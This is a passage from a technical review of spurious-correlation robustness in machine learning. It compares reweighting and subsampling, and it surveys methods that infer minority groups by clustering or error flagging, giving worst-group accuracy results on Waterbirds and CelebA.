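On the full data, the spurious feature requires less memorisation than the core feature, so the maximum-margin classifier relies on it. The classifier fits all 100 minority training examples but fails on new ones, whose noise patterns are different. Giving each minority example a weight of 19 would balance the objective, but the classifier would still have to memorise 320 examples to use the core feature and only 100 to use the spurious one. Subsampling the majority group can make the core feature the one that requires less memorisation. By this simple count, that happens once fewer than 525 majority examples remain, so the groups need not be equal in size.

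The count treats every memorised example as equally costly. In the proof, the shortest classifier that relies on the spurious feature has a squared length of at most

γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ²_noise

while any classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a squared length of at least

γ₃ n / σ²_noise

Here n is the number of examples, n_min is the number of minority examples, σ²_noise is the total variance of the noise features, and the γs are constants. The first expression grows with n_min and the second with n, so the model relies on the spurious feature when the minority is a small enough fraction of the data.

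The theorem itself needs a far larger imbalance than the example. Its conditions are:

- at least 100 minority examples, and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them
- a core feature with a noise variance of at least 1
- a spurious feature with a noise variance of at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- σ²_noise of at most n_maj/600²

If N is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds with high probability, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below one quarter. The second result assumes unlimited data, a ratio of exactly 2,000 to 1, a core noise variance of 1 and a spurious feature with no noise.

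With 200,000 majority examples, the smallest number the theorem allows, the variance of the spurious feature can be at most about 0.004. The theorem therefore describes a shortcut with almost no noise. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that networks may rely on real shortcuts for other reasons. For example, a bird's shape might predict the label very accurately but be harder for a network to compute than the colour of the background.

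### Larger networks in practice

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether networks behave in the same way by training models of different sizes with reweighting. On CelebA, they varied the width of a convolutional network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the network widened, the training error fell to zero and the average test error also fell, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%.

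In one Waterbirds experiment, researchers ran logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained image network and varied the number of combinations. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 combinations, which could not fit all its training data. No model that fitted all the data had a worst-group error below 42.4%.

After subsampling, larger models had lower error both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, the large subsampled network and the best small reweighted network had similar average errors (11.1% and 11.3%), but the subsampled network's worst-group error was more than ten percentage points lower. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that low worst-group error seems to require giving up either the large model or most of the data.

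Experiments on artificial data support the memorisation account more directly. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them from the majority, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large models no longer did worse when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with uninformative noise, made the majority and minority the same size, or made the spurious feature noisier than the core feature. Each of these changes should matter if the number of memorised examples determines the solution. The experiments do not prove that the wide CelebA network failed for the same reason, since nobody can separate its core, spurious and noise features so cleanly.

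### When weights still have an effect

The argument concerns the end point of training, which may take a long time to reach. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs with 17 different class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random starting points. The comparison favours the first figure, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting. Even so, changing the class weights made no more difference than changing the random starting point.

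They also removed images from one class and then weighted the loss to compensate. The networks still labeled too many test images as the larger class, so the weighting had not undone the effect of the removal. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect of weighting fades, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern.

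Stopping early keeps some of the benefit of reweighting. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* calculates how much the weights speed up learning about rare classes in a simplified two-layer linear network. Half of the classes are common and half are rare, and each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one. Without weights, the network first learns to tell the common classes apart, then to tell common from rare, and finally to tell the rare classes apart. The delay between the first and last of these steps, as a multiple of the time taken by the first, is

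√R − 1

When each example has a weight proportional to one over the square root of its class's frequency, the delay becomes

√2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1

which never exceeds 0.41. For R = 100, the weights reduce the delay from 9 to 0.29. Both versions of the network finish with the same outputs on the training data, so the weights affect only the route.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, also preserves the effect of the weights. It stops the parameter vector from growing without limit, so the shift of (ln ω_i)/c never disappears. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit the parameters, did not. They object that the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of a penalty unrelated to the desired balance between classes. Batch normalisation,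 which rescales values inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they could not fully explain.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that a strong L2 penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models on both image tasks, though it raised their average error. On CelebA, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error. Subsampled models did reasonably well at most penalty strengths, so they needed less tuning.

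### Pretrained models

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for only a few epochs, which may be too few for the example weights to lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton tested this by training BERT, a pretrained language model that is small by current standards, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, compared with the three or four epochs normally used to fine-tune BERT. Language models that pass through their training text only about once are even further from fitting every example, so the maximum-margin argument does not directly apply to them.

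*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning pretrained models on a small balanced set could make them significantly more robust than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. This comparison supports balancing, but it does not show whether removing examples works better than weighting them.

For one common way of adapting a trained network, weighting has the advantage. The method keeps the network's embeddings fixed and retrains only the final layer on new data. The final layer often has fewer parameters than there are examples, so it cannot fit all of them. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed this case for two classes whose embeddings follow bell-shaped distributions. They let π be the minority's share of the data and δ the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of examples.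 With a squared loss, the minority weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. If the minority makes up 20% of the data and there is one dimension for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 but the formula gives 7. When each class's mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the paper's formulas give an error of 5.5% for both classes with the formula's weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it discards 60% of the examples while the number of parameters stays the same.

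The formula works only if δ is below 2π. With a 20% minority, no weight can equalise the errors once there are more than two dimensions for every five examples, because the minority has the higher error however large its weight.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs, counting only the few dimensions that accounted for 99% of the variation in the embeddings. They retrained the final layer to recognise straight hair using 20 photographs, only about four of which were from the rarer class. The larger weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the ratio of class sizes, although the formula did not predict the best weight exactly.

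*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives each example its own weight and adjusts it during training to improve performance on the worst group. On Waterbirds, this raised the weight of the minority groups and lowered that of landbirds on land, but the groups' total weights were not equal in the best models. Examples within a group also ended up with different weights. Equal group totals are therefore a reasonable starting point for reweighting, but not necessarily the best setting.

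### Why discarding examples can help

Discarding data can reduce worst-group error, even though error normally falls as a data set grows. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain this by looking at the outermost examples of each class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values. In a bell-shaped distribution, the highest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. If one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, the larger class extends further towards the smaller one. The maximum-margin boundary, halfway between the outermost examples, is then about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to the middle, apart from random variation.

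If the values have a fixed limit, as in a uniform distribution, both classes come close to that limit and the boundary stays near the middle, so subsampling brings no benefit. Standard learning theory does not account for this dependence on the tails of the distribution. It bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits the data, and that bound is always worse for a smaller data set.

When the imbalance is between groups within each class, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. The outermost majority examples can extend so far that the minority examples no longer touch the margin. The classifier is then the same as it would be without the minority examples, and it relies on the spurious feature.

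Chaudhuri and colleagues checked whether this low-dimensional theory could apply to photographs by reducing a network's embeddings to four dimensions. Retraining the final layer on balanced data with these reduced embeddings raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA, almost the same gains as with the full embeddings. The values of the main feature on Waterbirds also had tails, unlike a uniform distribution. These findings fit the theory but do not rule out memorisation or other causes.

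Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, take a different approach and ask what any training method could guarantee. They measure excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error, on test data with equal numbers from each group. When the two groups are the two classes, every method has some data distribution on which its expected excess risk is at least

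(1/600) · n_min^(−1/3)

The number of majority examples does not appear in the bound. Even with perfect knowledge of the common class, a method needs examples of the rare class to determine where the rare class is more likely. Chatterji and colleagues then show that a simple method matches this bound up to a constant factor. The method subsamples the data, divides the range of inputs into intervals and predicts the more frequent label in each.

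The result changes when the groups share the same rule for assigning labels but differ in their inputs. Let τ be the overlap between the groups' input distributions, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions. The lower bound is now

1 / (200 · [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

With 100 minority and 1,900 majority examples, the quantity in square brackets is 200 when there is no overlap and 1,100 when τ is 0.5. Majority examples can therefore be useful when the groups overlap substantially, and subsampling discards that information. The optimality result also concerns the hardest distributions within a broad class, so another method could do better on a particular data set, especially if it exploits known structure in the data.

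Chatterji and colleagues trained networks with reweighting and early stopping on 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points. Adding only cat images gave little or no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both at the original ratio of five to one was less than two points better than adding dog images alone.

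### When a larger minority share does not help

Raising a group's share of the training data is different from adding examples of that group, and raising the share alone can make results worse. In *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed standard training of a network with one hidden layer. In their setting, each group's inputs form a bell-shaped cloud, and the same rule determines the labels in every group, so there is no spurious correlation to remove. They proved error bounds that depend on how widely each cloud spreads. If all the clouds' centres are equally far from zero, raising the share of the group with the smallest spread improves the bounds, while raising the share of the group with the largest spread makes them worse, even for that group. Widely spread inputs push the network's units towards their maximum or minimum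 outputs, where the gradient carries little information.

Simulations with two groups agreed with the bounds. When the minority group had a tenth of the majority's variance, raising its share from zero to one half lowered both the minority's test loss and the overall test loss. When the minority had ten times the majority's variance, raising its share to 30% increased both losses.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on 5,000 CelebA photographs while varying the proportions of men and women. Accuracy moved in opposite directions depending on which sex was the minority. They attribute this to the greater spread of the men's embeddings, but the difference in spread was only 4% (5.18 versus 4.97). This is weak support for the explanation, since CelebA photographs of men and women also differ in other ways, including how often the hair is blond.

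## Finding unlabelled groups by clustering

Labelling training data by group is laborious: for CivilComments, it means noting every identity that each comment mentions. Pseudo-groups are a cheaper substitute. Most methods produce them in four steps:

1. Train a first network on the task in the standard way, often for only a few epochs.
2. Record each training example's embedding, or the network's output for it.
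3. Divide the examples of each class into clusters.
4. Train a second network, or retrain part of the first, with balanced sampling across the clusters.

The clustering takes place within each class because the groups here are combinations of a label and an attribute. The network has learned to separate the classes, so clustering all the examples together would mostly reproduce the labels.

### Why a biased first network helps

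Suppose the first network identifies birds purely by their background. It then classifies waterbirds on water and landbirds on land correctly and gets the rest wrong, so its errors are exactly the minority examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out what happens when the bias is less than total. Let ρ be the share of examples whose attribute matches the label, and ε the probability that a prediction departs from the attribute. The minority's share of the errors is

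(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the errors, about 14 times their share of the data. For ε = 0.2 they make up 17%. The formula assumes that departures from the background are equally likely in every group, as random mistakes would be. A network that has begun to recognise the birds departs from the background mainly on minority examples. Its errors are still mostly minority examples, but they include fewer of the minority's members.

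The network's outputs carry similar information. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Each feature's contribution to the output then grows steadily, at a rate proportional to

- ‖v_c‖² · n_c / n for the core feature of class c
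- ‖v_s‖² · (n_{c,s} − n_{c′,s}) / n for a spurious feature s

Here ‖v‖ is the strength of a feature, n_c is the number of examples in class c, and n_{c,s} and n_{c′,s} are the numbers of examples with feature s in class c and in the other class, c′.

A dataset might contain 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Water appears behind 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds, so the background contributes 0.45 and the bird 0.5 if both features have strength 1. The output is then proportional to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for a waterbird on land. Noise makes the outputs vary around these values, but a clustering algorithm can often still separate the two groups. If the squared strength of the background is more than 1.11 times that of the bird, the output for waterbirds on land becomes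 negative and the network misclassifies them.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason to expect separation. If two groups within a class had identically distributed embeddings, the final layer would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the embeddings differ, and a larger gap implies a larger difference. The groups that most need balancing should thus be the easiest to find, although two distributions can differ without forming distinct clusters.

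A large network eventually fits its minority examples too, so methods that rely on training errors have to stop training the first network early. Other methods use embeddings from a fully trained network.

### GEORGE, pseudo-attributes and SPARE

GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) takes the embeddings from a network after standard training and compresses them with UMAP, an algorithm that maps points into fewer dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. It then clusters each class separately, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares an example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart. Ordinary k-means often missed small clusters, which are the most likely to be neglected groups, so GEORGE also clusters the data more finely and filters out the clusters that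 seem spurious. Finally, it trains a new network using group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

The quality of the embeddings made a large difference. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.7% with clusters from the first network's embeddings and 87.3% with clusters from those of BiT, a network pretrained on a much larger image collection. BiT's embeddings gave worse results on the other test sets, apparently because they lacked task-specific information.

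Clusters can reveal where a network performs poorly even when balancing them does not improve it. On a set of skin photographs, GEORGE separated benign lesions with a coloured patch beside them from those without one. In 70% of runs it also isolated benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, although the training labels did not distinguish them. Standard training scored 0.957 overall on AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The score fell to 0.875 when the only benign lesions counted were the biopsy cases. Training on the clusters barely changed this, at 0.876, but knowing about the gap helps a hospital decide how far to trust the model.

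Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, fix the number of clusters instead. They train a network for 100 epochs, run k-means with k = 8 on its embeddings within each class, and train a second network in which every example of cluster k has the weight

ω_k = L_k / N_k

where L_k is the cluster's current average loss and N_k its size. A cluster's total weight, N_k ω_k, is therefore equal to its average loss. If all the losses were the same, this would be ordinary balancing by reweighting; otherwise, harder clusters count for more.

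An experiment on CelebA hair colour separated the effects of cluster size and loss. Worst-group accuracy was 41.0% under standard training, 57.4% when the weights depended only on loss, 76.6% when they depended only on size, and 82.5% when they depended on both. Most of the gain came from evening out the cluster sizes. Results were stable for any k of at least 4.

SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, clusters much earlier, after one or two epochs on the standard test sets. It applies k-means to the network's outputs within each class, chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, and draws example i from a cluster of size |V| with probability

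p_i ∝ (1/|V|)^λ

This is the tempered rule with α = 1 − λ, so λ = 1 gives equal shares. SPARE uses λ = 1 when the silhouette score is at least 0.9 and raises λ to 2 or 3 when the clusters are less distinct, so that small clusters supply more draws than large ones. If a class has clusters of 900 and 100 examples, the smaller one supplies 9 times as many draws as the larger at λ = 2 and 81 times as many at λ = 3. SPARE used λ = 3 for both classes of Waterbirds.

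The sampling rule seems to account for much of SPARE's performance. On Waterbirds, SPARE's clusters gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% with group DRO and 91.6% with SPARE's own sampling rule. Yang and colleagues chose the clustering epoch by comparing the clusters with true groups in the validation data. They clustered outputs on some test sets and embeddings on CelebA, choosing whichever improved worst-group accuracy most. These results therefore depend on some group labels, though none from the training set.

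They also tried SPARE on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, which had no group labels. The clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and often mistook frogs for insects. Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect, and found that SPARE had raised accuracy on the minority group of frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy had fallen from 96.0% to 95.4%. They chose the clustering epoch by average accuracy on the test data, so this result is weaker evidence than one from data not used for tuning.

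### Splitting each class by the nearest centre

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, do away with the choice of k. Their method, called Neutralizing Spurious Features, begins with a network that has completed standard training and leaves its embeddings fixed. It then works as follows:

1. Average the embeddings of each class to obtain one centre per class.
2. Find the class centre nearest to each example. Within a class, the examples nearest to their own centre form one pseudo-group, and those nearer to another class's centre form the other.
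3. Average each pseudo-group separately and take the midpoint of the two averages as the new centre of the class.
4. Learn a rescaling of each embedding coordinate that brings examples close to the new centre of their class.
5. Train a new final layer on the rescaled embeddings, with equal numbers of examples from the two kinds of pseudo-group.

If every example in a class is nearest to that class's centre, step 2 finds no second pseudo-group, so the method leaves that class out of step 4. Step 5 omits any minority example that is still nearer to another class's centre after the rescaling.

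An example with two coordinates shows why the midpoint is useful. The first coordinate represents the background (+1.5 for water, −1.5 for land), and the second represents the bird (+1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds). If the background matches the bird 95% of the time, the class centres are (1.35, 1) and (−1.35, −1). A waterbird on land, at (−1.5, 1), has a squared distance of 8.1 from its own centre and 4.0 from the landbirds' centre, so it joins the minority pseudo-group. The midpoint of the two waterbird pseudo-groups is (0, 1), where the backgrounds cancel out. To move all waterbirds to this point, the network must shrink the first coordinate to zero and leave the second unchanged, so it can no longer use the background.

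Li and colleagues prove that the split is exact in a simple model of this kind when

(2ρ − 1)² B⁴ > 1

where B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to a core feature of strength 1. At ρ = 0.95, B² must exceed 1.11, the same threshold at which the early network in SPARE's analysis starts to misclassify the minority. At ρ = 0.6, B² must exceed 5. The method can therefore miss a weak shortcut, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. The model is also generous to the method, because its core feature has no noise.

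The thresholds match because step 2 marks the examples that a nearest-centre classifier would get wrong. In this respect the method is closer to flagging errors than to k-means. It can flag errors after full training partly because Li and colleagues fit the rescaling on validation data, which the network has not memorised.

They tested the two main components separately on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with standard training, 86.9% with balanced sampling of the pseudo-groups alone, 87.9% with rescaling alone and 91.4% with both. It was only 74.0% when they learned the rescaling from randomly chosen examples instead of the pseudo-groups. This control matters because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the Waterbirds validation set, which could have helped the method even with meaningless pseudo-groups.

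Results on other data were more mixed. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.1%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO with true labels, but average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.4%. On CheXpert chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%.

On CivilComments, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.1% to 79.5% and lowered average accuracy from 92.3% to 87.2%. Group DRO reached 69.9% on the worst group, but it is a weak baseline here because it was trained on only four groups, defined by toxicity and whether a comment mentioned any listed identity, whereas the standard test has 16 overlapping groups. In all these experiments, Li and colleagues evaluated the network from the last training epoch and used no group labels to choose it.

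### A tree of latent groups

The methods above discard the clusters after training. Garg and colleagues instead build the division into the network, which they call a neural classification tree. It has a shared body and, at first, one output node for each class. After one to three epochs of training, correctly classified examples go to an "easy" child of their node, and misclassified examples go to a "hard" child. The network then trains again to predict the child node.

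With landbirds as node 0 and waterbirds as node 1, the rule for the next node is

ℓ_next = 2ℓ + d

where d is 0 if the prediction was correct and 1 if it was wrong. A misclassified waterbird thus moves to node 3 and a correctly classified one to node 2. Another round can split these nodes again. At test time the network chooses the end node, or leaf, with the highest score. Halving the leaf's number once per split and rounding down gives the class, while the leaf itself indicates the pseudo-group.

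Hard leaves have an extra hidden layer because their examples are more difficult. If a hard leaf has fewer than 20 training examples, it merges with its easy sibling. After the first split on Waterbirds, the hard landbird leaf received 82% of test images of landbirds on water. On CelebA, the hard blond leaf received 73% of blond men.

The leaves differ greatly in size, so Garg and colleagues use one of three balancing rules:

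- *Leaf weights* multiply each example's loss by N / (K n_j), where N is the number of training examples, K the number of leaves and n_j the size of the leaf. The weight cannot exceed 40.
- *Downsampling* is subsampling with a fresh selection in every epoch.
- *Geometric-mean sampling* draws (n_1 · n_2 · … · n_K)^(1/K) examples from each leaf, repeating examples from small leaves where necessary.

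For leaves of 9,000, 900, 90 and 10 examples, geometric-mean sampling draws 292 from each. Leaf weights would give each example in the smallest leaf a weight of 250, but the cap reduces this to 40. The Waterbirds experiments used leaf weights because downsampling would have left only about 100 examples per leaf. The CelebA experiments used downsampling because even the smallest leaf was large and leaf weights made training unstable.

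To decide how deep the tree should be, Garg and colleagues need an estimate of worst-group accuracy that does not depend on group labels. They sort the validation examples by the second-round leaf that the network predicts for them, and take the lowest accuracy in any leaf. A further split is acceptable if this score, the pseudo-worst-group accuracy, is no lower than

p* − 1.96 √(p*(1 − p*) / n)

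where p* is the best score so far and n is the number of examples in the worst leaf. With p* = 0.82 and n = 100, the next score can drop to about 0.74. If it falls further, splitting stops and the method returns the depth with the best score. The same score guided the choice of checkpoint, sampling rule and other settings. On Waterbirds and CelebA it ranked checkpoints much as true worst-group accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.92, where 1 means the same order. The second split was rarely worth making on these two sets. Average worst-group accuracy went from 87.8% to 86.8% on Waterbirds and from 86.1% to 82.0% on CelebA.

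Garg and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for separate leaves. They consider a background feature of strength 2 and a core feature of strength 1, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The best single linear classifier ignores the background and has a worst-group error of 15.9%. A separate classifier for each group could also use the background, which is a reliable clue once the group is known, and would have an error of 1.3%.

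This advantage disappears if the group is unknown at test time. When all combinations of bird and background are equally common, the background alone gives no information about the bird. Any classifier that sees only the two features, including a tree, then has an average error across the groups of at least 15.9%, and its worst-group error is at least as high as that average. The tree's good results must therefore have another explanation, such as better balancing during training.

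The method does little when the minority is easy to learn. In one task, the network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training data contained few eights. Standard training achieved 93.9% on the worst group, the tree 93.7%, and group DRO with true labels 96.8%. The network classified many eights correctly in the first round, so they went to the easy leaf. The rank correlation between the pseudo-score and true worst-group accuracy was only 0.43. The tree helped more in a task where each class of digits had a colour that matched in 99.5% of the training images. Standard training scored 0.0% on the worst group and 20.1% on average, the tree 72.9% and 88.4%, and group DRO 78.5% and 90.6%.

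### Flagging single examples

A simpler approach skips clustering and flags individual examples. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first network for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second network on a data set that contains each misclassified example λ_up times and every other example once. On CelebA, the first network trained for one epoch and misclassified about a tenth of the photographs, so setting λ_up to 50 made the second training set about six times as large as the original.

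The number of flagged examples and λ_up together determine each group's share of the training, and the procedure does not aim to make these shares equal. Liu and colleagues tune λ_up and the first network's training time on validation data with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, without those labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

Two experiments on Waterbirds show that Just Train Twice works largely by changing the balance between groups. When Liu and colleagues replaced every flagged example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they removed waterbirds on water from the flagged set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, even though the background matches the bird in these images. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data, so flagging some of them also helps correct the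 class imbalance.

Keeping the flagged set fixed was important. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the set was updated every 50 epochs, but 77.1% when it was updated every 10. The second network's errors change as it learns, so frequent updates shift weight away from examples that still need it.

Data with several shortcuts are harder for this approach. UrbanCars combines photographs of city and country cars with matching backgrounds and objects, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Yang and colleagues found that Just Train Twice reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. When the first network trained for one epoch, accuracy dropped by 40.1 percentage points on cars for which neither the background nor the object matched. With SPARE, the drop was 8.9 points. Their explanation is that the error set misses many minority examples, so the ones it contains need a very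 large weight, which amplifies any other pattern they share. Overall, SPARE reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group and 96.6% on average. Standard training reached 28.4% and 97.6%, and group DRO reached 75.2% and 91.6%.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a way to find groups that still works once the network makes no training errors. A fully trained network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but fits many minority examples individually, so small changes to an image should change the network's prediction more often for minority examples. Kumar blurs each training image enough to remove fine detail and checks whether the predicted class changes. Within each class, the images whose prediction changes form one pseudo-group and the rest form another. Kumar then trains a new network on equal expected shares from each pseudo-group.

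On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Most of the images whose prediction changed still came from the majority groups, which are much larger. The experiment used no group labels at any stage, but it covered only one data set, one random seed and one amount of blur. It shows that the signal exists, but not how reliable it is or how it compares with clustering under the same conditions.

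### Accuracy with pseudo-groups and with true groups

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. The true-label column shows results for group DRO, except in the blurring row, where Kumar sampled equally from the true groups. The average for pseudo-attributes weights every group equally. For blurring, it is the plain average over the Waterbirds test set, which has far more minority examples than the training set.

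| Method | Test set | Standard training | Pseudo-groups or flags | True labels | Group labels used to choose the model or its settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Waterbirds | 63.3 / 97.3 | 76.2 / 95.7 | 90.7 / 92.7 | No |
| | CelebA | 40.3 / 95.7 | 53.7 / 94.6 | 89.3 / 92.8 | No |
| Pseudo-attributes | Waterbirds | 62.4 / 84.6 | 71.4 / 87.1 | 80.8 / 89.0 | Not stated |
| | CelebA | 41.0 / 80.4 | 82.5 / 90.2 | 87.9 / 91.4 | Not stated |
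| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 | Yes |
| | CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 | Yes |
| SPARE | Waterbirds | 62.6 / 97.3 | 91.6 / 96.2 | 89.9 / 92.0 | Yes |
| | CelebA | 47.7 / 94.9 | 90.3 / 91.1 | 88.9 / 93.9 | Yes |
| *Let Samples Speak* | Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 91.1 / 95.7 | 91.4 / 93.5 | No |
| | CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 84.3 / 88.7 | 88.9 / 92.9 | No |
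| Classification tree | Waterbirds | 63.3 / 97.3 | 88.0 / 92.8 | 90.7 / 92.7 | No |
| | CelebA | 40.3 / 95.7 | 86.1 / 88.4 | 89.3 / 92.8 | No |
| Blurring | Waterbirds | 57.3 / 85.8 | 80.8 / 88.9 | 85.8 / 92.3 | No |

Every method raised worst-group accuracy on these two test sets, and the recent ones come within about five percentage points of training with true labels. However, the baseline scores for standard training range from 57.3% to 72.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds. The 72.6% in the rows for *Let Samples Speak* comes from Liu and colleagues, who tuned standard training with group labels, so this comparison favours the baseline.

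SPARE and group DRO differ in how they sample as well as in which groups they use, so SPARE's lead does not show that its clusters are better than the true groups. On Waterbirds, SPARE gives small clusters more than an equal share. When group DRO was applied to both, SPARE's clusters reached 87.6% and the true groups 89.9%. A fairer test would apply SPARE's steeper sampling rule to the true groups, but none of these comparisons includes one.

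Using group labels to choose a model also makes the methods hard to rank. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice among the methods that need no group labels for validation, although Liu and colleagues used them. For GEORGE, selecting the checkpoint by true worst-group accuracy on validation data raised the result on Waterbirds from 76.2% to 83.8% without changing the clusters.

On CelebA, Just Train Twice, SPARE, *Let Samples Speak* and the classification tree all lowered average accuracy more than group DRO with true labels did. GEORGE lowered it less, but also raised worst-group accuracy far less. *Let Samples Speak* and the classification tree both lost about seven points of average accuracy compared with standard training, whereas group DRO lost about three and did better on the worst group. One likely reason is that many examples end up in the wrong pseudo-group, so balancing the pseudo-groups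 also changes the weight of examples that needed no correction.

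## When the clusters do not match the groups

If a sampler draws equally from K clusters, the minority's share of the draws is

s = (1/K) Σ_j m_j

where m_j is the fraction of cluster j that belongs to the minority. Cluster sizes do not appear in the formula, so the result depends entirely on how the algorithm divides the minority among the clusters. The table shows five ways of clustering a class with 950 majority and 50 minority examples.

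| What the algorithm does | Clusters (majority + minority) | Minority share of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the groups exactly | 950 + 0, 0 + 50 | 50% |
| Mixes the groups | 800 + 10, 150 + 40 | 11% |
| Splits the majority | 240 + 0, 240 + 0, 240 + 0, 230 + 0, 0 + 50 | 20% |
| Absorbs the minority into a large cluster | 700 + 50, 250 + 0 | 3.3% |
| Follows image brightness | 475 + 25, 475 + 25 | 5% |

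Random sampling would draw 5% of examples from the minority group. Balancing across clusters lowers that share when a large cluster absorbs the minority. If the minority instead forms two pure clusters and the majority forms one, balancing raises the minority's share to 67%.

Absorption is a particular risk with k-means, which reduces the total squared distance between examples and their cluster centres. Ten unusual examples add little to that total, so the algorithm can often reduce it more by splitting a large group than by giving the ten their own centre.

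### Clustering heatmaps to find tiny groups

The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested automatic group labels under hard conditions. It used four image collections in two versions each, plus a small medical set. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, and each minority group had only ten, eight for training and two for validation. The researchers trained a network on each of the nine sets in the standard way and then tried to correct it with five methods:

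- *Deep feature reweighting* retrains the final layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.
- *Group DRO* gives more weight to groups with high losses.
- *P-ClArC* finds the direction that represents the shortcut inside the network and removes it.
- *RR-ClArC* trains the network further, with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) alters images until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

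Every method except CFKD needs group labels. The researchers ran the other four once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy computes a heatmap of what influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps, so images that the network classifies by a shortcut should end up in the same cluster.

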